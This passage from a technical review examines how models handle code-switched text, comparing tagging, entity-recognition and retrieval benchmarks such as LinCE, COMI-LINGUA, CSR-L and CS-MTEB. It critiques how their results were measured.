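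The table gives the test scores, with the number of parameters in millions. The Arabic column is for Modern Standard and Egyptian Arabic.

| Model | Parameters | Average | Entities: Hindi-English | Entities: Spanish-English | Entities: Arabic | Tagging: Hindi-English | Tagging: Spanish-English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 108 | 75.80 | 74.46 | 61.15 | 59.44 | 87.02 | 96.92 |
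| mBERT | 177 | 77.08 | 72.57 | 64.05 | 65.39 | 86.30 | 97.07 |
| Hierarchical meta-embeddings | 36 | 77.64 | 73.78 | 63.06 | 66.14 | 88.55 | 96.66 |
| XLM-R base | 278 | 78.75 | 75.72 | 64.95 | 65.13 | 91.00 | 96.96 |
| Ensemble of hierarchical models | 45 | 79.17 | 75.97 | 65.11 | 68.71 | 89.30 | 96.78 |
| XLM-R large | 565 | 80.96 | 80.70 | 69.55 | 65.78 | 91.59 | 97.18 |

XLM-R large has the best average, 1.8 points above the ensemble, but uses about thirteen times as many parameters. The single hierarchical model scores slightly higher than mBERT with a fifth of the parameters. Winata and colleagues conclude that pretraining on many languages does not guarantee good representations of mixed text.

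The ensemble's lead over XLM-R base is less impressive than it looks, because voting added 1.5 points to the hierarchical model and Winata and colleagues did not try voting with XLM-R. Among single models, XLM-R base scores 1.1 points higher than the meta-embeddings. XLM-R large may also have been at a disadvantage, because its embedding layer had to stay fixed during training for the model to fit on one graphics card.

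The hierarchical model is smaller and uses less memory. For a 512-token input, its intermediate results take up 155 MB, compared with 597 MB in mBERT and XLM-R base and 1,541 MB in XLM-R large. However, it runs no faster than mBERT on tweet-length inputs, and the timings exclude splitting the text with a separate tokeniser for each language.

The mBERT scores in the table are borrowed from Aguilar and colleagues' tests with romanised Hindi, and the English BERT scores come from LinCE's public leaderboard. Winata and colleagues also ran a version of mBERT themselves on the development set, with Hindi in Devanagari. It tagged parts of speech better than the borrowed version (90.42 against 87.86) but found entities less well (68.08 against 72.94). Capital letters help to pick out names, so their absence may explain the lower entity score. Devanagari has none, and the version that Winata and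 colleagues ran ignores them in English too.

### What the averages hide

All six models score between 96.66 and 97.18 on Spanish-English part-of-speech tagging, so including this task mainly narrows the differences between their average scores. Even small transformers without pretraining reached about 94.5 on the development set, although they scored only 19 and 33 on Spanish-English entity recognition.

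*Leveraging Pretrained Word Embeddings for Part-of-Speech Tagging of Code Switching Data* (AlGhamdi and Diab, 2019) attributes the high accuracy on the Miami conversations mainly to infrequent switching, since only about 6% of the points in that corpus are switch points. Its own results for four language pairs suggest another explanation. The table gives the number of training words, the share of switch points, and accuracy with random starting vectors and with the best pretrained ones.

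| Language pair | Training words | Switch points | Random vectors | Best pretrained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish-English | 268,464 | 6% | 95.33 | 96.55 |
| Standard and Egyptian Arabic | 133,357 | 39% | 89.12 | 92.90 |
| Standard and Levantine Arabic | 45,167 | 30% | 88.90 | 92.92 |
| Hindi-English | 19,695 | 15% | 69.87 | 86.01 |

Accuracy follows the amount of training data much more closely than the frequency of switching, particularly with random vectors. The Arabic pairs switch most often, at least twice as often as Hindi-English, yet they score well above it. The varieties of Arabic also share much of their vocabulary, and Hindi-English tweets have irregular spelling, so the table cannot isolate the effect of data. But it suggests that Spanish-English tagging is easy largely because taggers have many labelled sentences to learn from. Pretrained vectors add 16 points to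 Hindi-English tagging and only 1 to Spanish-English.

Training data in the wrong form is much less useful. On the Miami conversations, taggers with vectors for only one language and no special training for mixed text scored 50.30 and 71.21, while a tagger that started from random vectors scored 95.33.

A second surprise in the LinCE results is that English BERT beats mBERT on both Hindi-English tasks, by 1.9 points on entities and 0.7 on tagging. This is plausible for Hindi in Latin letters, because mBERT learned its Hindi in Devanagari and so has little advantage. But the result may not be reliable. When Chopra and colleagues tested lower-case versions of the two models on what appear to be the same tweets, mBERT scored 89.27 to English BERT's 84.01 on tagging, and 74.20 to 65.93 on entities.

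The ensemble beats XLM-R large only on the Arabic task, by 68.71 to 65.78 on the test set. On the development set, XLM-R large was ahead by 85.19 to 81.67. Every model scored at least 12 points lower on the test set, which suggests that the test tweets differ considerably from the development tweets. XLM-R large dropped the most. Voting may have made the ensemble more robust to the change, as Winata and colleagues intended, but the result could also be chance, since there was only one test set and no repeated runs. If the Arabic result was chance, XLM-R large is the best of the six models on every task, and the argument for meta-embeddings is their smaller size.

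### Errors at switch points

Overall accuracy can also hide errors around switches, because most neighbouring words are in the same language. One sentence that Chopra and colleagues examined is *enjoying garam garam alu paratha and kullad ki chai* ("enjoying hot potato flatbread and tea in a clay cup"). The only English words are *enjoying* and *and*; the rest are Hindi. One tagger called *kullad* ("clay cup"), which comes right after a switch to Hindi, an adjective, but labelled every other word correctly.

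A character-based version of BERT was less accurate at language switches than overall, especially at switches out of English. On Hindi-English tagging, its accuracy was 89.84% overall, 87.91% at switches into English and 82.62% at switches into Hindi. On the Miami conversations, it was 96.88% overall, 93.82% at switches into English and 88.59% at switches into Spanish.

The switches into Hindi were harder even though the training tweets contained more of them. Chopra and colleagues confirmed this with several sizes of training set and describe it as a bias of the pretrained model toward one direction of switching. But the word after a switch into Hindi is a romanised Hindi word, often with irregular spelling, and the cause could equally be that such words are harder to label wherever they occur. Accuracy on Hindi words that follow other Hindi words would help separate the two explanations,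 but Chopra and colleagues give only overall scores and scores at switch points.

Entities show a different pattern. In Hindi-English tweets, accuracy was higher at switches into English (96.92%) than overall (95.45%). In Spanish-English tweets, accuracy was lower at switches into English (83.28%) than at switches into Spanish (93.35%). Switch points are therefore not always harder than other places in a sentence, and the harder direction depends on the task. The kinds of words speakers insert probably matter. For example, a Spanish tweet may switch to English for a film title or product name, which is harder to recognise than ordinary words.

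Chopra and colleagues also found that accuracy on proper nouns and interjections differed by about 99 percentage points between the two switch directions, with most of the errors at switches into English. For determiners, the gap was reversed, at about 98 points. Gaps this large require nearly perfect accuracy in one direction and almost none in the other. They may come from labels that hardly ever occur after one kind of switch, so these figures deserve less weight than the overall ones.

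Short insertions also cause tagging errors. AlGhamdi and Diab found that almost all their models made mistakes in most of the mixed sentences with only one or two inserted words. These insertions are the most common kind of mixing, and they give the tagger little context in the inserted word's own language.

### Self-training on the harder direction

To reduce these errors, Chopra and colleagues used self-training, in which a model labels new sentences and then learns from its own labels. Their version favours sentences with many switches in the harder direction. It has four steps:

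1. Train a tagger on the labelled sentences and find the direction in which it does worse.
2. Train a second model, the annotator, on the labelled sentences that contain mostly switches in that direction.
3. Let the annotator label new sentences with many such switches.
4. Add these sentences to the training data, retrain both models and repeat.

A simple ratio decides which sentences qualify:

s = switches out of English / switches into English

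The sentence about *kullad* has two switches out of English and one into it, so s is 2. If switches out of English are harder than switches into it, the program selects sentences with s above 1.

The table gives F1 at switch points before and after self-training.

| Task | Into English, before | Into English, after | Out of English, before | Out of English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi-English tagging | 86.11 | 86.34 | 80.23 | 85.01 |
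| Spanish-English tagging | 90.97 | 93.42 | 85.38 | 88.12 |
| Hindi-English entities | 84.84 | 78.78 | 77.41 | 80.70 |
| Spanish-English entities | 47.73 | 56.62 | 58.19 | 62.29 |

The harder direction improved by 3 to 9 points on all four tasks. Adding the same number of randomly chosen sentences changed its scores by at most 1.5 points and usually made them slightly worse, so the choice of sentences mattered. After self-training, the tagger correctly labelled *kullad* as a noun.

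The smaller gap between the two directions, which Chopra and colleagues emphasise, is a poor measure of success. On Hindi-English entities, the gap shrank from 7.4 points to 1.9 largely because the easier direction got 6 points worse. On Spanish-English tagging, both directions improved by similar amounts, so the gap shrank only from 5.6 points to 5.3, although they report the reduction as 3%.

Overall accuracy barely changed on any task. The largest gain was 0.17 points, on Spanish-English tagging. We would expect a gain of about this size. If 6% of words are at switch points and accuracy there rises by roughly 2 points, overall accuracy rises by 0.06 × 2 = 0.12 points. An improvement that matters to someone who writes mixed sentences can therefore have almost no effect on overall accuracy.

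The new sentences came from the validation and test sets, without their labels. The annotator labeled them for training, so Chopra and colleagues evaluated the final model on sentences it had already trained on. The comparison with random selection is still informative if both methods drew on the same sentences, but the gains could be smaller on text the model has never processed.

### Prompted models and entities

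All the models described so far learned from labelled sentences. A prompted large language model instead receives a list of labels in its instructions, with few or no examples. Whether prompting now works better depends on the type of label and how much explanation the prompt includes.

Shirke, Shembade and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Study of Pre-Trained BERT and Large Language Models*, compared how well the two kinds of model label people, organisations and locations in 3,637 Hindi-English sentences. They trained seven encoders on 80% of the sentences and tested them on the rest. Three of the encoders, including HingBERT, had already been trained on real mixed Hindi-English text. They also prompted Google's Gemini Pro to label the test sentences without giving it examples.

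| Model | Pretraining text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | English | 70.77 | 73.53 | 72.12 |
| RoBERTa | English | 75.91 | 76.57 | 76.24 |
| IndicBERT | Indian languages | 78.66 | 74.40 | 76.47 |
| MuRIL | Indian languages | 76.92 | 78.09 | 77.50 |
| HingRoBERTa | Mixed Hindi-English added | 78.47 | 78.30 | 78.39 |
| HingMBERT | Mixed Hindi-English added | 75.80 | 82.21 | 78.87 |
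| HingBERT | Mixed Hindi-English added | 78.81 | 80.69 | 79.74 |
| Gemini Pro, prompted | General | 67.16 | 58.04 | 62.24 |

Gemini scored 17.5 points below HingBERT and 10 below an ordinary English BERT. Its recall was especially low, so it missed many annotated entities. The three models with mixed pretraining did best, but HingBERT's lead over MuRIL was only 2 points, on a test set with fewer than 900 entities.

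The encoders also had an advantage that has little to do with mixed language. They had learned from about 2,900 labelled sentences what these annotators count as an organisation and where an entity begins and ends, whereas Gemini had to infer these conventions without that training.

*COMI-LINGUA* (Sheth, Beniwal and Singh, 2025) shows how much a better prompt can help. The dataset contains Hindi-English sentences from news, social media and official sources, written in Latin letters, Devanagari or both. Three annotators labelled about 25,000 sentences for each task, 5,000 of which served as a test set. The table gives F1 with and without an example in the prompt.

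| Model | Language: none / one | Part of speech: none / one | Entities: none / one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7 / 93.8 | 70.1 / 78.9 | 60.1 / 76.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1 / 92.5 | 69.0 / 79.3 | 56.7 / 85.0 |
| Command A | 91.8 / 91.3 | 68.6 / 69.5 | 66.6 / 77.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 73.3 / 89.3 | 68.9 / 84.1 | 66.8 / 78.4 |
| Microsoft's language identifier | 74.4 | – | – |
| codeswitch, a labelling toolkit | – | 88.2 | 81.2 |

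Claude's F1 on entities rose by 28 points when the prompt included one example. A single sentence cannot teach a model much about Hindi or English, so such a large jump suggests that Claude had been using the wrong format or definitions. In the entity prompt that Sheth and colleagues print, the version with an example also adds a definition of every entity type and an instruction to break words only at spaces.

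With the fuller prompt, Claude overtook codeswitch on entities. But these entities include hashtags, user mentions and emoji, which a program can recognise from a single character, so the score of 85.0 can't be compared with the LinCE scores. GPT-4o still made some mistakes with ordinary entities, labelling *Union Home Minister* as an organisation and *Holi*, the festival, as a date.

The entity scores in CodeMixBench do not establish that prompted models have overtaken XLM-R large, which has an F1 of 69.55 on Spanish-English entities. GPT-4o averages 91.61 across four language pairs, but Yang and Chai call these scores F1 in their results and accuracy in their description of the method. If they are accuracies, GPT-4o does worse than a program that labels no entities at all, with 92.00 against 97.5 on Spanish-English and 86.11 against 88.1 on the Arabic pair.

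Prompting has a clearer advantage when labelled sentences are scarce. GPT-4o identified entities in TurEngMix's Turkish-English posts far better than encoders trained on only 200 posts.

### Prompted models on parts of speech and language

The trained models were still well ahead on part-of-speech tagging. Yang and Chai tested on LinCE's Hindi-English development set of 160 tweets and on 1,000 sentences sampled from its Spanish-English development set. Winata and colleagues had tested their models on the same development sets, so the accuracies are roughly comparable.

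| Model | Hindi-English | Spanish-English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, one example | 72.23 | 89.32 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 71.70 | 87.58 |
| Hierarchical meta-embeddings, trained | 92.01 | 98.66 |
| XLM-R large, trained | 92.78 | 97.20 |

GPT-4o is 21 points behind XLM-R large on Hindi-English and nearly 10 behind on Spanish-English. The trained models could again learn the annotators' conventions. In the Hindi-English tweets, 790 of the 3,476 tokens have the label X, which covers items such as abbreviations and foreign words. The tag set also separates negative particles from other particles, and question words from other pronouns. The prompt listed the labels without defining them, and its one example could hardly cover them all. A model might therefore lose many points even on tweets it interprets correctly.

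COMI-LINGUA gives a similar ranking, with the codeswitch toolkit at 88.2 and the best prompted model, Llama 3.3, at 84.1. But the comparison favours codeswitch, because the annotators started from its part-of-speech tags and changed about 15% of them. Where they left a debatable tag unchanged, codeswitch got credit for it, while a model that chose another reasonable tag was marked wrong. The true gap may be smaller than 4 points, or Llama may be ahead.

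Prompted models do best at identifying the language of each word. GPT-4o and Claude scored above 92 on COMI-LINGUA, far above Microsoft's identifier, even though that tool had drafted the labels. In CodeMixBench, GPT-4o's accuracy was 89.84% on Hindi-English and 88.26% on Spanish-English, but 76.30% on text mixing two varieties of Arabic, which share a script and many words. Neither study trained an encoder on the same data. In GLUECoS, mBERT reached an F1 of about 96 on both language identification datasets, so these results don't show that prompting outperforms training on this task.

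Models also tend to rely on script when they identify languages. Sheth and colleagues found that models often labelled English words written in Devanagari, such as कोड ("code") and ओलंपिक ("Olympic"), as Hindi. Some of these labels are defensible, since such words may well be borrowings.

None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024 and Command A from March 2025. On CodeMixBench, average accuracy on language identification rose from 69.9% with the instruction-following version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to 83.1% with GPT-4o. Accuracy on parts of speech rose only from 75.9% to 80.5%, and GPT-4o did no better there than GPT-4 Turbo. More capable models may since have closed the gap. But if much of it comes from undefined labels, a fairer test would give a current model the annotators' guidelines and a few dozen labelled sentences, and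 score it on the LinCE test set alongside XLM-R large.

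## Searching and comparing texts with mixed-language queries

A bilingual user might search for *Should teachers get 终身教职?*, using the Chinese word for "tenure". The search engine has to find documents about tenure, which may all be in English, but it doesn't have to label the words of the query.

### Ranking documents by sentence embeddings

Many search engines turn the query and each document into a single vector, called a sentence embedding even if the text is longer than a sentence. They compute the document vectors in advance. When a query q arrives, the program encodes it, scores every document d by cosine similarity (the dot product of the two vectors, divided by the product of their lengths), and lists the highest scores first. Encoders such as mBERT did not learn to compare whole texts, so embedding models for search also learn from queries paired with relevant passages, usually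 with a contrastive loss:

loss = −log [exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / the sum of exp(s(q, d)/τ) over all the passages]

Here s is the score, d⁺ is the relevant passage, and τ is a small constant. The sum includes d⁺ and some irrelevant passages. The loss is low when d⁺ scores well above the irrelevant passages.

Other search methods compare texts in more detail. BM25, an older method without embeddings, counts the words that a query and a document share and gives rare words more weight. A late-interaction model such as ColBERT keeps one vector per token, finds the most similar document token for each query token, and adds up these similarities. A cross-encoder processes the query and a document together. This is slow, so search engines normally use it only to rerank a short list that a faster method has found.

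The usual measure of a ranking is nDCG@10, or normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each result adds its relevance grade, divided by a discount that grows with its position i:

DCG@10 = the sum of gradeᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to 10

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / the DCG@10 of the best possible order

In *webis touche2020 v3 CSR L*, a collection of arguments with mixed-language queries, the grades run from 0 to 2. If one document has grade 2, another has grade 1, and all others have 0, the best order gives 2/1 + 1/1.58 = 2.63. A search engine that puts the grade 2 document first and the grade 1 document third gets 2/1 + 1/2 = 2.5, so its nDCG is 2.5 / 2.63 = 0.95. A search engine that puts the grade 1 document second and the grade 2 document third has an nDCG of 0.62. Papers usually multiply the score by 100.

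### English queries with Chinese and Japanese phrases

The query about tenure comes from CSR-L, a benchmark that Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, made from four English test collections. Three of the researchers, all native Chinese speakers with professional English and Japanese, rewrote the queries and left the documents in English. One person mixed in Chinese or Japanese phrases, and another checked the result and could edit or discard it. Their instructions were to keep the meaning and rough length of each query and to write something a bilingual might realistically type.

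Touché 2020 has 49 questions on controversial topics and about 304,000 arguments. TREC-COVID has 50 questions and about 171,000 scientific documents. HumanEval has 158 programming tasks, each with one matching piece of code. FollowIR tests whether a search engine follows instructions such as excluding documents that mention the year 1990. Its own measure, p-MRR, is positive if the ranking changes as instructed, negative if it changes the opposite way, and zero if the instruction has no effect.

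The table gives scores for the original English queries and the English-Chinese ones. All are nDCG@10 except those for FollowIR.

| Model | Touché: English / mixed | HumanEval: English / mixed | TREC-COVID: English / mixed | FollowIR: English / mixed | Average: English / mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 60.3 / 37.7 | 35.0 / 41.8 | 55.6 / 46.4 | −0.6 / −1.8 | 37.59 / 31.03 |
| ColBERT v2 | 61.6 / 29.3 | 40.3 / 42.5 | 69.3 / 53.7 | −1.0 / −0.5 | 42.57 / 31.26 |
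| e5-large-v2 | 42.5 / 22.9 | 80.7 / 72.9 | 66.6 / 50.4 | −1.0 / −5.0 | 47.22 / 35.32 |
| bge-m3 | 55.0 / 50.0 | 61.3 / 59.3 | 54.7 / 52.3 | −2.9 / −3.0 | 42.03 / 39.65 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 71.7 / 61.3 | 94.2 / 94.4 | 89.4 / 81.7 | 5.1 / 4.1 | 65.11 / 60.37 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 75.8 / 68.6 | 99.2 / 98.9 | 94.7 / 89.7 | 9.9 / 7.6 | 69.88 / 66.20 |

Every model's average score fell. With Chinese phrases in the queries, the English-centred e5-large-v2 lost 11.9 points, while the multilingual Qwen3-Embedding-8B lost 3.7. With Japanese phrases, the losses were 12.5 and 3.9. The averages understate the damage to ordinary search because they include FollowIR, where scores are close to zero with any query. On the other three collections, e5-large-v2 lost 14.5 points with Chinese phrases and Qwen3-Embedding-8B lost 4.2.

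Most of the loss is on Touché and TREC-COVID, where a short question may have its most important term in Chinese. In one query, BM25 cannot match 终身教职 to *tenure*, so the only useful word left is *teachers*. The programming queries are longer, and the annotators left code and function names unchanged. In one of them, the Chinese part means "Note: do not modify the original array. Example:". BM25 improved on these tasks, perhaps because the Chinese replaced common English words that match many programs.

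Zeng and colleagues found that cross-encoders were no more robust than the other methods. But in the main test, the cross-encoders scored every document in the collection, which is not how search engines use them. In a more realistic test in an appendix, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B picked 100 documents and a cross-encoder reordered them. Without reranking, the embedding model lost 10.4 points on Touché and 7.8 on TREC-COVID when the queries were mixed. Adding Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B cut these losses by about half, to 5.4 and 3.3.

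The models' familiarity with the English queries could also explain part of the gap. All four collections are public, and a model trained on their queries would score lower after any rewording, even in English. Zeng and colleagues therefore tested two models on a newer collection of legal cases, with queries that a language model had converted to mixed-language text. The multilingual mE5-large's score fell from 41.89 to 23.83, and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's from 34.80 to 31.85. Familiarity is thus unlikely to explain the whole gap, though comparing against reworded English queries would test this more directly.

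### Two clouds of query vectors

Zeng and colleagues link the lower scores to a shift in the query vectors. They plotted the English and mixed queries in three dimensions. The two sets formed separate clouds for e5-large-v2 but overlapped much more for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. On Touché, the centres of the clouds were 0.25 apart for e5-large-v2 and 0.20 apart for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

A shift like this doesn't necessarily change the ranking. If mixing adds the same vector c to every query, each document's score, before dividing by the lengths, changes by c · d, where d is the document's vector. In the earlier example with made-up Hindi vectors, a shared offset distorted the ranking because it favoured one English sentence over the other. But if c mainly represents the presence of Chinese, and all the documents are in English, c · d may be nearly the same for every document and leave their order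 unchanged. The harm comes from changes that differ between queries, such as a vector that no longer reflects the word for "tenure", and the distance between two centres doesn't measure those changes. The distances are also hard to compare across models, because some models spread their vectors more widely than others.

Zhu, Huang and Kan (2026), in *When Does Mixing Help?*, measured the position of individual mixed queries. They had a language model mix English queries with their Chinese translations in different proportions, and encoded all the versions with bge-m3. If e, z and m are the vectors of the English, Chinese and mixed versions, two numbers describe where m lies:

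r = (m − e) · (z − e) / |z − e|²

δ = |(m − e) − r(z − e)| / |z − e|

The value of r is 0 at the English query and 1 at the Chinese one, and δ is the distance from the straight line between them. For example, if the English query is e = (1, 0), the Chinese query is z = (0.6, 0.8) and the mixed query is m = (0.8, 0.5), then r = 0.6 and δ = 0.05, so the mixed query is 60% of the way to the Chinese one and close to the line. In the real data, r rose steadily with the share of Chinese, and δ stayed small. In this model, at least, a shift away from the English queries is mostly a shift toward their translations, and similar tests on three more language pairs led to the same conclusion. A fully Chinese query would be even further from the English one than a mixed query is.

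### Fully translated queries as a control

Mixing languages in a query also leaves fewer words in the documents' language. Researchers need a fully translated query as a control to separate this effect from the effect of mixing. If a Chinese version of the tenure question scores below the mixed version on the same English documents, the mixed version may score below the English one because it contains less English. If the mixed version scores below both single-language versions, mixing itself is the more likely cause.

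CSR-L has no fully translated queries, and the paper's appendices don't add any for English documents. The closest test in the appendices uses Chinese documents and compares Chinese queries with mixed Chinese-English ones. With the mixed queries, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B fell from 60.19 to 55.56, and two other models fell by more than 7 points. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect does not depend on moving away from English. That is reasonable, but the mixed queries again have fewer words in the documents' language, so the test has the same confound with the languages reversed.

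*MiLQ* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, has each query in English, in another language and in a mix of the two, so the unmixed versions serve as a control. Bilinguals wrote the mixed versions. One German query, *Bruch einer Ölpipeline in Sibirien* ("rupture of an oil pipeline in Siberia"), became *Information über den Rupture einer Oil Pipeline in Siberia*. The benchmark has 151 queries in each of Swahili, Somali, Finnish, German and French for searching English news articles, and 44 to 47 in each of Chinese, Persian and Russian for searching documents in those languages. When other bilinguals chose which version they would use, the mixed one got the most votes on average.

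Kim and colleagues trained three late-interaction models that differed only in their training data. Mono-Distill was trained on queries and documents in the same language, Cross-Distill on queries in one language and documents in another, and Mixed-Distill on text that a program had code-switched using a bilingual dictionary. The comparison also includes BM25 and mContriever, a multilingual embedding model. In the table, "native" means the language other than English. Scores for English documents are MAP@100, which averages the precision of the list at each relevant document. Scores for native documents are nDCG@20, so they can't be compared with the scores for English documents.

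| Method | English documents: native / mixed / English query | Native documents: native / mixed / English query |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10.07 / 36.29 / 48.71 | 32.19 / 11.94 / 2.31 |
| mContriever | 23.94 / 31.05 / 34.88 | 28.34 / 21.75 / 20.73 |
| Mono-Distill | 28.60 / 45.89 / 57.93 | 47.92 / 44.94 / 43.16 |
| Mixed-Distill | 35.41 / 50.55 / 56.60 | 48.20 / 47.51 / 49.14 |
| Cross-Distill | 41.42 / 51.44 / 51.48 | 48.44 / 46.30 / 49.40 |

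On English documents, mixed queries did much better than fully native-language ones with every method. With Cross-Distill, they did as well as English queries on average, and better than either single-language version in German and French. The English words seem to account for much of the advantage over native-language queries. Mono-Distill scored 3.12 on Somali queries but 34.46 on Somali-English ones. When Kim and colleagues compared token vectors for a German query about intellectual property, the English phrase *Intellectual Property Rights* matched an English passage more closely than *Intellektuelle Eigentumsrechte* did.

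The mixed queries also kept most of their meaning. When Kim and colleagues machine-translated them into English before searching with Mono-Distill, the average score was 56.84, about a point below the 57.93 for the original English queries.

Results on the native documents give some evidence that mixing languages itself lowers scores. Mixed-Distill and Cross-Distill both scored lower on mixed queries than on native or English ones. This was true for both models in Chinese and Persian, and for Cross-Distill in Russian. Having fewer words in the documents' language can't explain these results, because English queries have fewer still. But on average the mixed queries scored only 0.7 and 2.1 points below the native ones, and there were fewer than 50 queries per language. Small losses of meaning in the rewriting could also have caused a gap this size.

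Zhu and colleagues found the same dependence on document language for English and Chinese, the pair in CSR-L. As the share of Chinese in the query grew, bge-m3's scores fell on English documents and rose on Chinese ones. Most of the loss in CSR-L therefore probably comes from the ordinary difficulty of searching across languages. Someone who types a mixed query still gets worse results than someone who types an English one, but better matching between languages might recover more of the loss than special treatment of switches.

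In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues averaged the vectors of a query and its translation in different proportions. The best average beat the better single-language query in 88 of 105 settings. Apart from a few gains close to zero, the improvements occurred only in settings without English documents. For Arabic documents, an equal mix of English and Arabic vectors gained 2.9 points. These results may not apply to queries that people write in mixed language, because averaging two complete translations gives the search engine the whole question twice, while a person who types *Should teachers get 终身教职?* expresses each part once. In the English-Chinese comparison, queries mixed word by word scored lower than the averaged vectors.

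### CS-MTEB and its reranking task

Zeng and colleagues built CS-MTEB to test more than search. It is a mixed-language version of part of MTEB, a widely used benchmark for text embeddings, and has 11 tasks of seven types. Rewriting this much text by hand was impractical, so they used a language model, MiMo-V2-Flash, to mix the English with each of nine other languages in turn. Two people rated 50 of the rewritten queries and gave them an average of 9.2 out of 10 for naturalness and 9.8 for keeping the meaning.

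Five of the tasks are search tasks, and the other six types have one task each. The overall score averages the seven types, so each of those six tasks counts as much as the five search tasks together. In the tasks that compare two sentences, only one sentence in each pair mixes languages. The table shows how each type contributes to the fall in the overall score for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B with Chinese.

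| Task type | English | Mixed | Fall | Contribution to the average (fall / 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 5.10 | 4.07 | 1.03 | 0.15 |
| Search | 73.67 | 69.69 | 3.98 | 0.57 |
| Clustering scientific papers | 68.21 | 61.70 | 6.51 | 0.93 |
| Classifying tweets by sentiment | 72.07 | 68.50 | 3.57 | 0.51 |
| Rating sentence similarity | 91.14 | 86.69 | 4.45 | 0.64 |
| Reranking forum questions | 63.09 | 37.13 | 25.96 | 3.71 |
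| Finding pairs of tweets with the same meaning | 75.55 | 72.90 | 2.65 | 0.38 |
| Average | 64.12 | 57.24 | 6.88 | |

The single reranking task accounts for 3.7 of the 6.9 points. Its questions come from AskUbuntu, a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. According to Embeddings Benchmark, the project behind MTEB, pairs of questions were labeled by hand as similar or non-similar. Zeng and colleagues suggest that reranking is more fragile because it requires precise ordering.

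The similar falls across languages suggest a cause other than mixing. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the reranking score fell by 26.0 points for Chinese, 25.8 for Japanese, 27.1 for German and 26.9 for Spanish. If mixing were the cause, we would expect more variation between languages, especially as the same model's sentence similarity score, which also depends on comparing two short texts, fell by only 4 to 6 points. The cause could instead be the way Zeng and colleagues rebuilt the task. For example, the original task might rank a short list of candidates for each question, while the rebuilt version ranks all the candidates together, which is much harder. We don't know whether this happened. Running the original English questions through the rebuilt task would settle the question, because a score near 37 would rule out mixing as the cause.

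The table for the other five languages (Korean, French, Italian, Portuguese and Dutch) probably has its column labels in the wrong order. It lists reranking scores between 66 and 69 for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, above the English score of 63.09, and clustering scores between 35 and 37, about half the English score. The numbers under "clustering" closely match the reranking scores for the first four languages, and the remaining columns also make sense after a similar rearrangement. If the labels are wrong, the reranking score fell by about the same amount in all nine languages.

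Leaving out the reranking task reduces the losses but doesn't remove them. With Chinese, the average score on the other six task types falls by 3.7 points for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, 6.2 for the multilingual Arctic-Embed-m-v2.0 and 11.4 for e5-large-v2. The largest overall fall that Zeng and colleagues report, 27% for e5-large-v2 with Chinese, shrinks to 21%. This model did especially badly on sentence similarity, where its score fell from 84.55 to 59.42. It was trained mainly on English, and adding Chinese words to its vocabulary recovers part of its loss in CSR-L.

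The clustering result is also surprising, because Zeng and colleagues mixed only 10% of the document text. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B still lost 6.5 points with Chinese, more than it lost on sentiment. The clustering program may have grouped some papers by the presence of Chinese instead of by subject. In clustering, unlike in search, a shift shared by all the mixed texts can lower the score by itself.

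### Matching sentences and borrowing labels

Zeng and colleagues consider matching translations easier for current models than search. A translation has nearly the same meaning as its source, while a document that answers a question may share little of the question's wording or meaning. They cite the benchmark *MINERS* (Winata, Zhang and Adelani, 2024) as evidence that models match translations well, but its results on mixed-language text only partly support this.

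In the matching task, a program looks for each sentence's translation by choosing the nearest vector in the other language. The table gives F1 for pairs of single-language sentences and for pairs in which one sentence mixes languages.

| Model | Single-language pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 83.90 | 52.03 |
| Cohere-Embedv3 | 76.39 | 53.25 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 76.35 | 49.97 |
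| OpenAI-Embedv3 | 69.02 | 68.73 |
| XLM-R base | 17.79 | 10.61 |

OpenAI's model did about equally well on single-language and mixed pairs, but LaBSE, which was trained to match translations, scored 32 points lower on mixed pairs. Winata and colleagues conclude that most models struggle with mixed text. However, the two sets of pairs also differ in other ways. The single-language pairs cover many languages, while one of the two mixed datasets is *PHINC*, whose Hindi-English posts are in Latin letters with irregular spelling. Romanisation and spelling could therefore account for much of the gap.

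The vectors worked better for a simpler use, classifying the sentiment of mixed posts. The program found the ten training examples most similar to each post and took a majority vote of their labels. With OpenAI's vectors, this method reached 62.77%, slightly above the 62.28% of an XLM-R base model fine-tuned for the task. Even XLM-R base without fine-tuning reached 58.25%, although it matched few mixed sentences with their translations. The neighbours only have to share the post's sentiment, so vectors that represent a mixed sentence's meaning poorly can still be good enough to classify it.

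## How large language models read and continue mixed text

Answering a question requires closer reading than classifying a post's sentiment, because misreading one noun can lead to the wrong answer. Researchers usually test how well large language models read code-switched questions by mixing a second language into the questions of an English benchmark and measuring how far the score falls.

### Foreign nouns in English questions

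*Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced nouns in English test items with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones. The items came from Belebele (multiple-choice questions about a short passage), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and XNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced nouns in each English text with gaps, then filled the gaps with words from a translation of the same text. The replacements had to satisfy both Poplack's equivalence constraint and the matrix language frame model, so the sentences kept English grammar.

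The table gives accuracy over all three benchmarks, weighted by their size.

| Model | English | Arabic nouns | German nouns | French nouns | Chinese nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| ALLaM 7B | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
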